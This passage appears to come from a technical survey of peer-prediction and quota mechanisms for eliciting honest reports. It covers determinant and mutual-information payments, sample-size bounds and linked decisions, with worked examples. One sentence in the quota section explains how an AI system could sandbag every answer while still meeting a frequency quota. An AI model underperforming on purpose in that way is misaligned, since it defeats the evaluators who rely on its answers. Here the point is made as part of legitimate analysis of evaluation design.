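Mandal and colleagues correct the amount that the evaluator subtracts for each bonus question. They replace the product of that question's own probabilities with the average product over all pairs of penalty questions the evaluator might draw. The signs of the entries in the resulting matrix then determine which reports count as a match. If each of these matrices is symmetric and has no zero entries, the corrected mechanism is informed truthful. Another version handles questions whose answers are related, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine.

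The correction requires much more knowledge, since the evaluator must know or estimate the distribution of answers to every type of question. Mandal and colleagues tested their mechanism in simulations based on data from a maps platform. They counted a question as a separate type for each US state and each kind of business, which produced about 20,885 types.

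## How many questions are needed?

Two questions can be enough if the evaluator already knows which answers tend to go together. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* points out that Correlated Agreement needs only two, although its inventors described it with three, because the first reporter's answer to the bonus question can also serve as that reporter's penalty answer. An evaluator without that knowledge of how answers go together needs more questions.

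The number of questions needed depends on their purpose. In a yes/no batch, four are enough for honest answers to earn the highest average payment. In the yes/no example from the previous sections, about twenty are enough to learn fairly reliably whether the two reporters tend to agree. But it can take several hundred before the payment from one batch is good evidence of how well a particular reporter answered.

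### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck's *mutual-information framework* reduces the problem of finding a payment rule to finding a measure of how closely two sets of reports are related. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties this measure must have. It must be zero when the reports are unrelated, and it must never rise when a reporter *garbles* its signal, which means reporting a processed version of the signal instead of the signal itself. Lying, guessing and merging two grades are all garblings. The second property is called the *data processing inequality*, and it reflects the fact that processing one's own signal cannot add information about what someone else saw.

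Suppose each reporter's average payment equals such a measure. The first reporter cannot raise the measure by garbling, whatever the second does, so honesty is always a best choice. Payment rules with this property are *dominantly truthful*. The second reporter cannot raise the measure by garbling either, so no joint behaviour pays more than both being honest.

The best-known measure of this kind is Shannon's mutual information. For each pair of answers, it takes the ratio of the pair's actual probability to the probability it would have if the reporters answered independently. The measure is the average logarithm of this ratio. In the yes/no example, the measure is about 0.079.

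The evaluator, however, sees only reports, not probabilities. If it puts the observed frequencies into Shannon's formula, small batches give inflated scores. Suppose two reporters answer two questions by tossing fair coins. A quarter of the time, both give one yes and one no, which looks like a perfect relationship and scores ln 2, or 0.69. They therefore earn 0.17 on average without looking at anything.

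To avoid this, the evaluator needs an *unbiased estimator*, a payment whose average exactly equals the measure. Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* why few measures have one. The probability of any series of answers to d questions is a product of d probabilities, one for each question, so the average payment must be a polynomial of degree at most d in those probabilities. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of questions is enough to estimate it without bias.

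### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, had already found a measure that works, the square of a determinant. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. For the signals in the yes/no example, it is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975. With C possible answers, the mechanism works as follows:

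1. The evaluator gives both reporters the same 2C or more interchangeable questions, in separately shuffled orders. The reporters do not communicate.
2. The evaluator splits the questions into two parts, each with at least C questions, without regard to the answers.
3. For each part, it fills in a table with C rows and C columns. The entry in row i and column j is the number of questions to which the first reporter answered i and the second answered j.
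4. It pays each reporter the product of the two tables' determinants. If there are more than two reporters, each receives the sum of these products over all its peers.

The evaluator does not need to know how the signals are correlated. If reporters tend to disagree, both determinants tend to be negative, so their product still tends to be positive.

Honesty pays best because no strategy can increase the size of the determinant. Each reporter's strategy can be written as a table that gives the probability of every report for every signal. The determinant for the reports equals the determinant for the signals multiplied by the determinants of the two strategies. A strategy's determinant always lies between −1 and 1, and only honesty and relabelling strategies reach those limits. A reporter who flips a random tenth of its yes/no answers has a strategy determinant of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 =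 0.8. Since the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, this reporter earns 64 percent of what it would earn by being honest. A reporter who always says yes has a strategy determinant of zero and earns nothing.

The evaluator splits the batch to estimate the squared determinant without bias. If it squared the determinant of a single table, chance patterns would always count in the reporters' favour. On two questions, the coin tossers would earn 0.25 on average, almost as much as the 0.285 that honest reporters would earn in the example. When the evaluator multiplies determinants from separate halves, chance patterns are as likely to cost the coin tossers money as to earn it, so their average payment is zero. In effect, the first half shows whether the reporters tend to agree or disagree, and the evaluator pays them for doing the same in the second half.

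Each half of the batch needs at least C questions because with fewer, the determinant is always zero. The determinant is a sum of products, each taking one entry from every row and column of the table. A product is zero unless all C of its entries are above zero, and each question adds to only one entry. The full batch therefore needs at least four questions if they are yes/no, or ten if they are five-star ratings.

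Kong's proof assumes that each reporter uses the same strategy for every question in the batch. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule doesn't need this assumption when the questions are shuffled, because its average payment is linear in the distribution of reports. The determinant payment is not linear, so Kong has to make the assumption.

### Four questions worked through

With four yes/no questions, each half has two, and its determinant can take only three values:

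| Answers to the two questions in one half | Determinant | Probability if both are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes to one question and no to the other | 1 | 2 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.240 |
| They disagree on both questions, in opposite directions | −1 | 2 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.715 |

The average determinant for one half is 0.240 − 0.045 = 0.195, so the average payment is 0.195 × 0.195, or about 0.038. But the payment in a single batch is 1 about 6 percent of the time, −1 about 2 percent of the time, and zero the other 92 percent. Two honest reporters who both see yes on three images and no on the fourth agree on all four and still earn nothing, because the half with two yes answers has a determinant of zero.

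The average payments compare with those under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule as follows:

| What the reporters do | Dasgupta–Ghosh, per bonus question | Determinant, per batch of four |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.195 | 0.038 |
| One is honest, the other flips a random tenth of its answers | 0.156 | 0.024 |
| Both always say yes | 0 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other swaps yes and no | −0.195 | 0.038 |
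| Both swap yes and no | 0.195 | 0.038 |

The determinant mechanism, in the fourth row, does not rely on any knowledge of the correlations. As a result, a reporter who swaps its answers earns as much as an honest one, even if no other reporter swaps.

The incentive to be honest weakens quickly as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose two reporters always agree exactly on five-star ratings, and all five ratings are equally common. In a batch of ten questions, they earn something only if all five ratings appear in each half, which happens about once in 680 batches. Honesty still earns more than guessing on average, but a reporter would hardly notice the difference.

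The determinant mechanism breaks some ties that Correlated Agreement leaves. In the essay example from the previous section, markers who merge "weak" and "fair" leave an empty row in the table, so they earn nothing. But honest markers earn only about 0.00016 on average for a batch of six essays, so the evaluator would have to multiply the payments by several thousand to make the difference matter. This would magnify their random variation by the same factor.

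### Could fewer questions be enough?

For yes/no questions, Aznag and colleagues prove that three or fewer questions are too few for an unbiased estimate of any measure with the two required properties, except one that is always zero. With four or five questions, the squared determinant is the only such measure, up to a multiplying factor. With six, other measures also become possible.

Kong's 2026 paper extends the lower bound to any number of possible answers. If both reporters choose among C answers, 2C questions are necessary and sufficient. If one reporter gives five-star ratings and the other answers yes or no, the five-star reporter's average payment must always be zero, however many questions the evaluator asks. These lower bounds apply to payment rules that must work for every possible distribution of signals. The rules that need only two or three questions are consistent with these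 bounds because they rely on some knowledge of the correlations.

With three or more possible answers, the determinant can be zero even when the signals are related. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* gives an example in which two reviewers choose between "reject", "neutral" and "accept" for papers that are either good or bad. Each reviewer accepts 60 percent of the good papers and 20 percent of the bad ones, rejects 20 percent of the good and 60 percent of the bad, and is neutral about the rest. Their opinions are related, but the determinant is zero, so honest reviewers earn nothing on average. The determinant is also zero whenever the reporters' signals are related only through an underlying fact with fewer possible values than the answer scale. According to Kong's theorem, any other measure that meets the requirements and has an unbiased estimator from a fixed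 number of questions is zero in these cases too.

These bounds don't apply if the evaluator accepts a weaker guarantee. Kong describes a payment that needs only four questions, however many possible answers there are, and estimates the sum of the squared entries in the Delta matrix. It deters reporters from relabelling their answers, ignoring their signals or mixing the two, but not from every kind of garbling. In the essay example, markers who merged "weak" and "fair" would score 0.078, more than the 0.045 they would score by reporting honestly.

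The number of questions can also depend on the answers. Aznag and colleagues use the quadratic scoring rule to construct a measure that the evaluator can estimate without bias from fewer than three questions on average. The measure works for any number of possible answers, even if the two reporters have different numbers of options. Any garbling that changes what a report implies about the other reporter's signal strictly lowers the payment. However, the evaluator must be ready to ask many more questions in some cases.

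*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) generalises the determinant mechanism to give reporters better incentives to make an effort. Its more general measure, *volume mutual information*, is the volume of the set of joint distributions that garbling could produce from a given joint distribution of reports. This volume is larger when the original distribution is more informative. The evaluator can give some regions of the set more weight than others. If it chooses the weights from a suitable family of polynomials, it can estimate the measure from a fixed number of questions, and one choice of weights yields the squared determinant.

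If an evaluator wants to maximize the value of the answers minus the payments, the ideal rule pays a fixed amount when the reports are jointly informative enough and nothing otherwise. Applying this rule exactly would take infinitely many questions, but volume mechanisms can approximate it as closely as the evaluator likes. The determinant mechanism may be further from the ideal.

### Learning the correlations from the batch

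The evaluator can also learn the correlations from a large batch and then apply a rule that depends on them, as in a version of Correlated Agreement by Shnayder and colleagues. For yes/no questions, the evaluator only has to learn whether the reporters tend to agree. A rough calculation for the yes/no example suggests that with twenty shared questions, the evaluator would get this wrong about 5 percent of the time. If the evaluator then based the payment on separate questions, these mistakes would lower the average payment for honesty by about a tenth, from 0.195 to 0.176.

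With more possible answers, mistakes can make the guarantee approximate, so that honest reporting earns within ε of the best possible payment with probability 1 − δ. According to Kong's 2019 comparison, learned Correlated Agreement needs a number of questions proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². That number quadruples when ε is halved but grows slowly as δ shrinks, and an exact guarantee would require infinitely many questions.

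*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* develops a more general approach, called the variational method. The evaluator uses some of the questions to learn a scoring function and pays for the answers to the others. In the version based on Shannon's measure, the evaluator first estimates the ratio of how often each pair of answers occurs to how often it would occur by chance. The payment is 1 plus the logarithm of this ratio for the two answers to a bonus question, minus the ratio for a pair of penalty answers. If the ratios are correct, honest reporters in the yes/no example earn 0.079 on average, which equals Shannon's mutual information. With the same ratios, reporters who always said yes would lose 0.04.

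If the evaluator estimates the ratios badly, the average payment can only fall. Reporters therefore gain nothing by giving misleading answers to the learning questions. The coin tosser example shows that the evaluator would not have this protection if it calculated mutual information directly from the observed frequencies.

This method also needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² questions, as long as the right scoring function belongs to a sufficiently simple family the evaluator chose in advance. The number of questions then need not depend on the number of possible answers, and the paper extends the method to continuous quantities such as commuting times. An evaluator who instead estimates the whole joint distribution needs more questions as the number of answer pairs grows. Yes/no questions have 4 such pairs, and five-star ratings have 25. The paper reports that in some cases its method needs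 exponentially fewer questions than learned Correlated Agreement. The method also rewards the two reviewers whom the determinant mechanism leaves unpaid, because each of the three possible opinions leads a reviewer to expect something different about the other's opinion.

However, the guarantee remains approximate. The paper proves that when reporters have more than two possible answers, no fixed number of questions gives, in general, an unbiased estimate of the family of measures it uses.

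### How much one payment reveals

Payments only have to be right on average to give reporters an incentive, but an evaluator who wants to identify careless or dishonest reporters needs each payment to be reliable. In the four-question example, the standard deviation of the payment is 0.28, more than seven times the average. The evaluator would have to average about 220 batches, or 880 questions, for the expected result to be twice its standard error. Pooling the questions into one batch requires far fewer of them. With a single batch of 100 questions split into two halves of 50, the average payment is about twice its standard deviation.

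Aznag and colleagues improve on this with an estimator that doesn't depend on how the evaluator splits the batch. For four questions, it equals the payment averaged over the three ways of dividing the questions into pairs. In the example, this cuts the variance by about two fifths, though the payment is still zero about 85 percent of the time. They prove that no unbiased estimator of the squared determinant has a lower variance with the same fixed number of questions. An evaluator who can vary the number of questions can do better.

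Kong's 2019 paper gives a formula for how many questions make a payment reliable, but the formula is extremely conservative. For a 95 percent chance that the payment in the yes/no example falls within 50 percent of its average, the formula requires about 18 million questions, while a normal approximation suggests that about 350 would be enough.

With enough questions, the payments can also rank reporters by quality. Kong assumes that at least three reporters give informative answers and that reporters' signals are independent given the true answer. The difference between two reporters' average payments is then proportional to the difference in how closely their reports follow the truth, even though the evaluator never sees the true answers. The result no longer applies if reporters' mistakes are correlated.

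*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) compares payment rules by the amount of checking against known answers that would work equally well. As each reporter answered more questions, Correlated Agreement and another rule based on mutual information improved significantly, but simple payment for agreement did not.

### What more questions cannot settle

Some problems remain no matter how many questions are asked. Zheng and colleagues show that no payment rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium if the evaluator considers two distributions possible that differ only in the labels on one reporter's answers. The proof assumes that each reporter uses the same strategy on every question.

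In one example, two reporters classify things as "high" or "low". When the first reporter gives one of its answers, the second says "high" 80 percent of the time, and when it gives the other, the second says "high" 20 percent of the time. An evaluator who knows that the signals are positively correlated can tell that the answer with the 80 percent rate means "high", but one who thinks they may be negatively correlated cannot. Honesty under one distribution produces the same reports as swapping "high" and "low" under the other, so it must earn the same payment. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping under the first distribution, swapping would pay strictly more than honesty under the second. This is why the determinant mechanism cannot punish a reporter who swaps its answers while the other stays honest.

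A second theorem covers rules that score each of a reporter's answers separately, as Correlated Agreement does. Any such rule divides the possible beliefs about the other reporter's answer into regions with straight borders, and in each region a different report earns the highest expected score. Honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if reporters with different honest answers always hold beliefs in different regions.

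The borders may move as the overall frequencies of the other reporter's answers change, and a larger batch allows them to move in more complicated ways. But even a large batch cannot separate identical beliefs. Suppose there are two possible situations, and in both the other reporter likes half of all films. In the first, a reporter who thinks a film is "good" believes the other will like it with probability 0.6. In the second, a reporter who thinks a film is "excellent" believes the same. An evaluator who cannot rule out either situation cannot make both honest answers strictly best.

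A little outside knowledge can make a large difference. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, begin with an evaluator who has an unreliable answer key for yes/no questions but knows how often it is wrong in each direction. A *surrogate scoring rule* adjusts the payments so that each report earns, on average, what it would have earned if scored against the true answer.

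Suppose the key is wrong 20 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, and the evaluator wants to pay 1 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. It can pay 1.33 when the report matches the key and charge 0.33 when it does not. A correct report then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

Without such a key, Liu and Chen use the answer of a randomly chosen peer and estimate the peers' average error rates from the reports on many questions. The evaluator also needs one bit of information about how common the two true answers are. The method gives each question to three reporters. With many reporters, each may need to answer only about two questions, so a large batch need not mean much work for anyone.

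Honesty is then a best choice whatever strategies the others use, as long as each reporter applies one strategy to all its questions. On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports much as scores based on the true answers did. The method assumes that reporters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and that each reporter is equally error-prone on every question. It also becomes expensive when peers are unreliable. If they are wrong 45 percent of the time, a reporter in the simple example receives 5.5 for a match and pays 4.5 for a mismatch.

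## Can a batch discipline a single reporter who has no peer?

The payment rules in the previous sections mostly compare one reporter's answers with another's. An evaluator with a single reporter can't make that comparison, and it may not be able to pay for answers at all. If the reporter cares about the decisions that follow from its answers, the evaluator can still influence it with a *quota mechanism*, which fixes how often the reporter may give each answer across a batch. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) compares this to a grading curve, which limits how many A's an instructor can give.

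### Thirty prescriptions for a hundred patients

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, and each needs a drug with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Only the doctor can tell who needs it. She would like to prescribe it to everybody, but she cares most about the patients who need it. A prescription is worth 3 to her if the patient needs the drug and 1 if not, and withholding the drug is worth 0.

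If the evaluator asks about each patient separately and follows the reporter's advice, the reporter will say "needs it" every time, because both 3 and 1 are more than 0. Her answers contain no information, and about 70 patients get a drug they do not need.

Now suppose she must say "needs it" for exactly 30 of the 100 patients. Lying can no longer get her extra prescriptions. If she gives one to a patient who does not need it, she gains 1 but loses 3, because she has one fewer for the patients who do. She therefore serves the patients in need first.

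The quota is right only if exactly 30 patients need the drug. If 34 need it, four go without, and if 26 need it, four get it unnecessarily. The number of wrong decisions is the difference between 30 and the number of patients who need the drug. This difference averages about 3.6.

The doctor has to know about all her patients before she answers, since otherwise she could not tell where the prescriptions are worth most.

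### The general mechanism

The general theory comes from Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which *Econometrica* published in 2007. It allows for one or more reporters, and each reporter's signal is its own preference about a decision. The evaluator has a *target rule*, which states the decision it would make if it knew everyone's preferences. The mechanism works as follows:

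1. The evaluator links many independent copies of the same decision. Each reporter knows its own preferences on every copy, and its total satisfaction is the sum over the copies.
2. From the known distribution of preferences, the evaluator works out how often each signal should occur in the batch, rounded to whole numbers.
3. Each reporter reports one signal for every copy and must use each signal exactly that often.
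4. The evaluator applies the target rule to each copy as though the reports were true.

Even two copies of a decision can help. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, describe two people who must decide on a proposal. Each is for or against it, either strongly or mildly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But if the evaluator asks how much they care, both will say "strongly", so the evaluator can do no better than take a vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

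With two such proposals, the evaluator can require each person to call one important and the other less important. Someone who feels strongly about only one now has a reason to say which. Someone who cares equally about both picks one at random. When the two people disagree about a proposal and one cares more, the coin toss produces the wrong decision half the time. Linking the two proposals reduces this to a quarter of the time.

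Jackson and Sonnenschein's limit theorem shows that the mechanism has equilibria in which the probability of a wrong decision on any copy falls to zero as the number of copies grows. A reporter who is as truthful as the quota permits gets close to the average satisfaction the target rule would give it, whatever the other reporters do, so every equilibrium gives the reporters roughly that satisfaction. This result is stronger than peer prediction can offer, because uninformative equilibria always survive there.

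One reason the theorem holds is the law of large numbers. In a large batch, the actual frequency of each signal is usually close to its expected frequency, so the quota forces few lies. The other reason is that the target rule must be *ex ante Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other rule would give one reporter more satisfaction on average without giving another less. If a reporter could gain by exchanging its answers on two copies, a rule with that exchange built in would serve it better without making the others worse off, so the target rule would not be efficient.

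Efficiency in this sense depends only on the reporters' wishes. With only one reporter, the efficient rule is to give it whatever it likes best, which for the doctor means prescribing to everybody. So the original theorem does not explain why the quota works on her.

### Which reporters a quota can discipline

The doctor's case depends on a weaker condition called *cyclical monotonicity*. Suppose we arrange any group of different signals in a circle and give each one the decision meant for the next. The target rule is cyclically monotone if no such exchange would increase the reporter's total satisfaction. Under such a rule, the reporter cannot gain by rearranging the correct answers among the questions.

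With two signals, the only possible exchange is a swap. The doctor gets 3 + 0 = 3 if she prescribes to a patient who needs the drug and not to one who doesn't, but only 0 + 1 = 1 if she swaps the two decisions. The condition therefore holds even though she would like to prescribe to both. A lenient instructor also meets it, as long as the instructor values a higher grade more when the work is better.

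Matsushima, Miyazaki and Yagi (2010), in *Role of Linking Mechanisms in Multitask Agency with Hidden Information*, explain why this is the right condition for a single reporter. A quota blocks any lie that changes how often the reporter gives each answer. But a reporter can shuffle its answers among the questions without changing those frequencies, and neither a quota nor a payment based on the reports can detect this. The evaluator must therefore rely on the reporter not wanting to shuffle. Matsushima and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for an evaluator to get nearly all decisions right in a large enough batch. Ball and Kattwinkel confirm that combining linked decisions with payments makes no further target rules achievable.

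Quotas therefore fail against a reporter who wants the wrong answer on each question. Suppose a second doctor takes a cut when patients resell their pills. Patients who need the drug swallow it, so a prescription is worth only 1 to her if the patient needs it and 3 if not. She will give all 30 prescriptions to patients who do not need them, and she will meet the quota exactly. If 30 of the 100 patients need the drug, the results are:

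| What the doctor wants | Who gets the 30 prescriptions | Patients treated wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The drug for everyone, but most of all for those who need it | The 30 who need it | 0 |
| The drug for everyone, no matter who needs it | Any 30, for example at random | 42 on average |
| The drug for everyone, but most of all for those who do not need it | 30 who do not need it | 60 |

Choosing patients at random would do less harm than asking the second doctor. A larger batch would not help, because it would only give her more patients to choose from.

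If the possible answers are equally common, the reversal can be complete. Suppose that half of 100 statements are true and the reporter must call exactly 50 of them true. A reporter who wants the evaluator to be wrong can call every true statement false and every false one true, which meets the quota and gets all 100 wrong. The same trick works on a multiple-choice test in which each letter is correct equally often. A test-taker who wants to fail can work out the right answers and shift each one by a letter, while still using every letter as often as an expert would. A quota on answers therefore gives no protection against an AI system that sandbags on every question.

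Unlike the shared swap in peer prediction, this reversal needs no accomplice, and the reporter does strictly better by it than by being honest.

### One forced lie can lead to others

Jackson and Sonnenschein also stated that their mechanism has an equilibrium in which reporters lie as rarely as the quota permits. This is not quite right when there are more than two possible signals, as Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) point out in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*.

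Their counterexample has three equally likely signals, three questions and a quota of one answer of each kind. In medical terms, a doctor has three patients and must prescribe drugs A, B and C once each. Two of her patients need A and the third needs B, so someone has to get C. She could give C to one of the patients who need A, and only that patient would get the wrong drug. But suppose the doctor values the possible treatments as follows:

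| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient needs A** | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **Patient needs B** | 0 | 10 | 7 |

With one wrong prescription, her total is 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. If she instead gives B to the second patient and C to the third, two patients get the wrong drug, but her total is 10 + 8 + 7 = 25, so she prefers to lie twice.

Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". Its length is limited because a chain of lies that returned to an earlier signal would contain a loop. Within the loop, the doctor would only be giving patients each other's correct answers, so she could tell the truth there without losing anything. One forced lie can therefore lead to at most m − 1 lies in total, where m is the number of possible signals.

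Ball and colleagues accordingly loosened the definition of approximate truthfulness to allow up to m − 1 times the minimum number of lies. With two signals, this changes nothing. With more, the number of lies may be several times the minimum, but the limit theorem still holds because m stays fixed while the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

### How large the batch must be

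Ball and Kattwinkel give a bound for batches of any size, so an evaluator can use it to judge what to expect from 100 questions, which a limit theorem does not allow. Their quota mechanism is slightly different because a reporter may divide an answer, for instance by assigning a patient a 50 percent chance of the drug, so the quota does not have to be a whole number.

For any batch, the gap between the quota and the actual signals is the smallest share of signals that would have to change for the two to match. If the target rule is cyclically monotone, there is an equilibrium in which the share of wrong decisions is at most m − 1 times this gap. No other way of linking the decisions without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple in general.

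If the quota equals the true frequencies, the average share of wrong decisions for one reporter and K questions is at most

(m − 1)^1.5 / (2√K)

For the doctor with two signals and 100 patients, this is 1/20, or five patients, compared with the 3.6 calculated above. The formula gives these upper limits for other cases:

| Questions in the batch | 2 possible signals | 3 possible signals | 5 possible signals |
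|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 14.1% | 40.0% |
| 200 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Halving the limit takes four times as many questions. With one reporter and a target rule that involves no randomness, m can be the number of possible decisions instead of the number of signals. A grading curve with five grades therefore has the same limit whether raw scores run from 0 to 20 or from 0 to 100.

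These results assume that reporters work out their best answers under the quota, which can be difficult. However, Matsushima and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Engelmann and Grimm (2008) in which linking mechanisms worked well, and report similar success for storable votes, a related scheme that lets people save votes for the issues they care about most.

### When the quota is wrong

A larger batch reduces chance variation but doesn't correct an evaluator's mistaken belief about the frequencies. Small errors do limited damage, however, because with many questions the share of wrong decisions is at most about m − 1 times the error in the quota, where m is the number of options. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if a doctor has many patients and three medications to choose from, and the quota for one is one percentage point too low, under 2 percent of patients get the wrong medication.

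Large errors in the quota are more serious. If 40 percent of patients need the drug and the quota allows for 30 percent, one patient in ten wrongly goes without it, however many patients the doctor has. Such errors can easily happen when a regulator applies the same quota to doctors with different kinds of patients. They can also happen when patients' needs are not independent, as in an epidemic, because the share who need the drug may then be far from its usual value even in a large practice.

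The evaluator cannot solve this by learning the right quota from the doctor's reports. Each prescription is worth 3 to the doctor in a practice where all 100 patients need the drug, and 1 in a practice where none do. She wants as many prescriptions as possible in both, so in either case she would give whichever answers led to the most prescriptions. Ball and Kattwinkel prove more generally that, without payments, no way of linking decisions can achieve the same non-trivial target rule for every frequency in even a small range.

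If payments are possible, the evaluator can avoid the problem by charging the doctor 2 for each prescription and letting her choose freely. She would then prescribe to exactly the patients in need, however many there were. The evaluator has to know that the price must lie between 1 and 3, but not how common the need is. Setting a quota does require knowing how common the need is, though the evaluator can do it without knowing the doctor's exact values as long as cyclical monotonicity holds.

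Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, objects more broadly to relying on known frequencies. He requires honesty to be each person's best choice whatever the frequencies are and whatever the others report. For votes on a series of yes/no proposals, he finds that the outcome can then depend only on how much a person cares about one proposal relative to another. Someone who feels strongly about every proposal must be treated the same as someone who feels mildly about every one. An efficient rule would have to treat them differently, so no finite batch can be fully efficient under these conditions.

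Any scheme that meets Hortala-Vallve's requirement is equivalent to giving each person a fixed budget of votes to divide among the proposals. If the scheme must also adopt whatever everyone agrees on, it cannot take the strength of people's preferences into account, so linking the proposals is no better than holding separate votes.

This result is consistent with the limit theorem. Jackson and Sonnenschein require only that honesty benefit the reporter on average, given commonly known frequencies, and they accept some errors in every finite batch. Hortala-Vallve notes that his restriction matters less as the number of linked decisions grows. But his result shows how much the quota's effectiveness depends on the evaluator's prior knowledge.

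When there are several reporters, a quota does remove one kind of uncertainty, which is about what they believe about each other. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, two people vote for left, centre or right on many issues. The centre wins if they vote for opposite sides or both vote for the centre, and otherwise the side that got a vote wins. Without quotas, a voter who wants the centre but expects the other to lean right does best to vote left and cancel the other's vote. If each voter must cast a third of their votes for each position, both know that the other's votes will balance overall. Neither then has a reason to compensate, as long as they can't guess how the other will vote on a given issue.

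## What if the reporter chooses its answers after seeing the whole batch?

The guarantees for peer prediction in the earlier sections assume that a reporter answers each question using only its signal on that question. A doctor with a prescription quota breaks this assumption, because she must look at all her patients before deciding who gets a prescription.

Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, call such a strategy *task-independent*. A *task-dependent* strategy can base each answer on the signals for all the questions. Their example is a multiple-choice test-taker who avoids giving the same letter five times in a row, even if she believes it is right. A marker who grades each essay by comparing it with the others also uses a task-dependent strategy, and neither person is necessarily trying to cheat.

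A reporter who sees the whole batch before answering has many more strategies available. With three yes/no questions, a reporter who applies the same non-random rule to every question has four options: answer honestly, swap the answers, always say yes, or always say no. A task-dependent strategy specifies three answers for each of the eight possible combinations of signals, so there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, such strategies. A proof that honesty beats the other three simple rules leaves out nearly all of them.

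### What random order achieves

Suppose two reporters see ten yes/no questions in the same order and agree to say yes to the odd-numbered ones and no to the rest. They match on every bonus question but on only four ninths of the penalty pairs. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, they each earn 0.56 without working out any answers, almost three times the 0.195 they would earn by reporting honestly in the earlier yes/no example. If the evaluator shuffles the questions separately for each reporter, they match half the time on both bonus questions and penalty pairs, so they earn nothing on average.

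Shnayder and colleagues' result on shuffled questions covers every strategy that varies with a question's position. For example, a reporter who answers the first half of its list honestly and says yes to the rest earns 0.0975 against an honest peer, the same as if it tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to answer honestly or automatically say yes.

A reporter who sees that most of the answers are yes and then says no to a few questions is responding to the content of the batch, so it can do this whatever order the questions are in.

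Shuffling simplifies the problem. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that under their payment rules, described below, every strategy has the same average payment as some strategy that chooses each answer using only that question's signal and a count of the signals on the other questions. The evaluator can therefore ignore rules based on runs of letters and consider only rules based on how many times each letter came up. For three yes/no questions, that leaves 64 non-random strategies.

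### A lie that pays only in the right company

Seeing the whole batch does not make lying profitable on yes/no questions if the signals are positively correlated and the peer is honest. Suppose both reporters answer the same questions. On average, an answer earns the probability that it matches the peer's answer to that question, minus the average probability that it matches the peer's answers to the other questions. A reporter who saw yes on a question expects the peer to have said yes to it with probability 0.73. For each of the other questions, that probability is either 0.73 or 0.33, so the average is at most 0.73. Saying yes is therefore never worse than saying no.

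The incentive to answer honestly can disappear, though. A reporter that saw yes on all five questions in a batch expects to earn nothing whatever it says, because any answer it gives is as likely to match the peer's answer to one question as to another. If it dislikes long runs of the same answer, it can change some to no without lowering its expected earnings.

With three possible answers, a reporter can even gain by lying under Correlated Agreement when its peer is honest. Zhang and Schoenebeck found such cases by searching through random distributions by computer. In these cases, both reporters answer the same two questions, and the evaluator picks one at random to score. The reporter gains 1 if its answer to that question counts as a match with the peer's answer to the same question, and loses 1 if it counts as a match with the peer's answer to the other question.

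The following invented numbers fit their formula. Two markers grade essays as weak, fair or strong, with these probabilities:

| | Peer: weak | Peer: fair | Peer: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker: weak** | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **Marker: fair** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Marker: strong** | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

"Fair" and "strong" occur together slightly more often than they would by chance (0.10 against 0.09), so Correlated Agreement counts them as matching each other as well as themselves, while "weak" matches only "weak".

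Now suppose the marker thinks essay A is fair and essay B is strong. She expects her peer to call A weak with probability 0.33 and B weak with probability 0.20. Her options are:

| Essay scored | Her grade | Match on that essay | Match on the other essay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair (honest) | 0.667 | 0.800 | −0.133 |
| A | Weak | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| B | Strong (honest) | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.133 |

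If she is honest about both, the gain on B cancels the loss on A and she earns nothing on average. If she calls A weak, she earns 0.133. Her peer is less likely to call a fair essay weak than to call a randomly chosen essay weak, and the table of matches reflects this. But she knows that B is strong, so her peer is more likely to call A weak than to call B weak.

A marker who sees one fair and one strong essay can exaggerate the contrast by calling the fair one weak. If she does this every time and is otherwise honest, she earns 0.184 on average, compared with 0.16 for complete honesty. She would earn only 0.12 if she called every fair essay weak regardless of the other essay. The original theorem is correct for the task-independent strategies it considers, but it doesn't cover this profitable lie, which depends on both essays.

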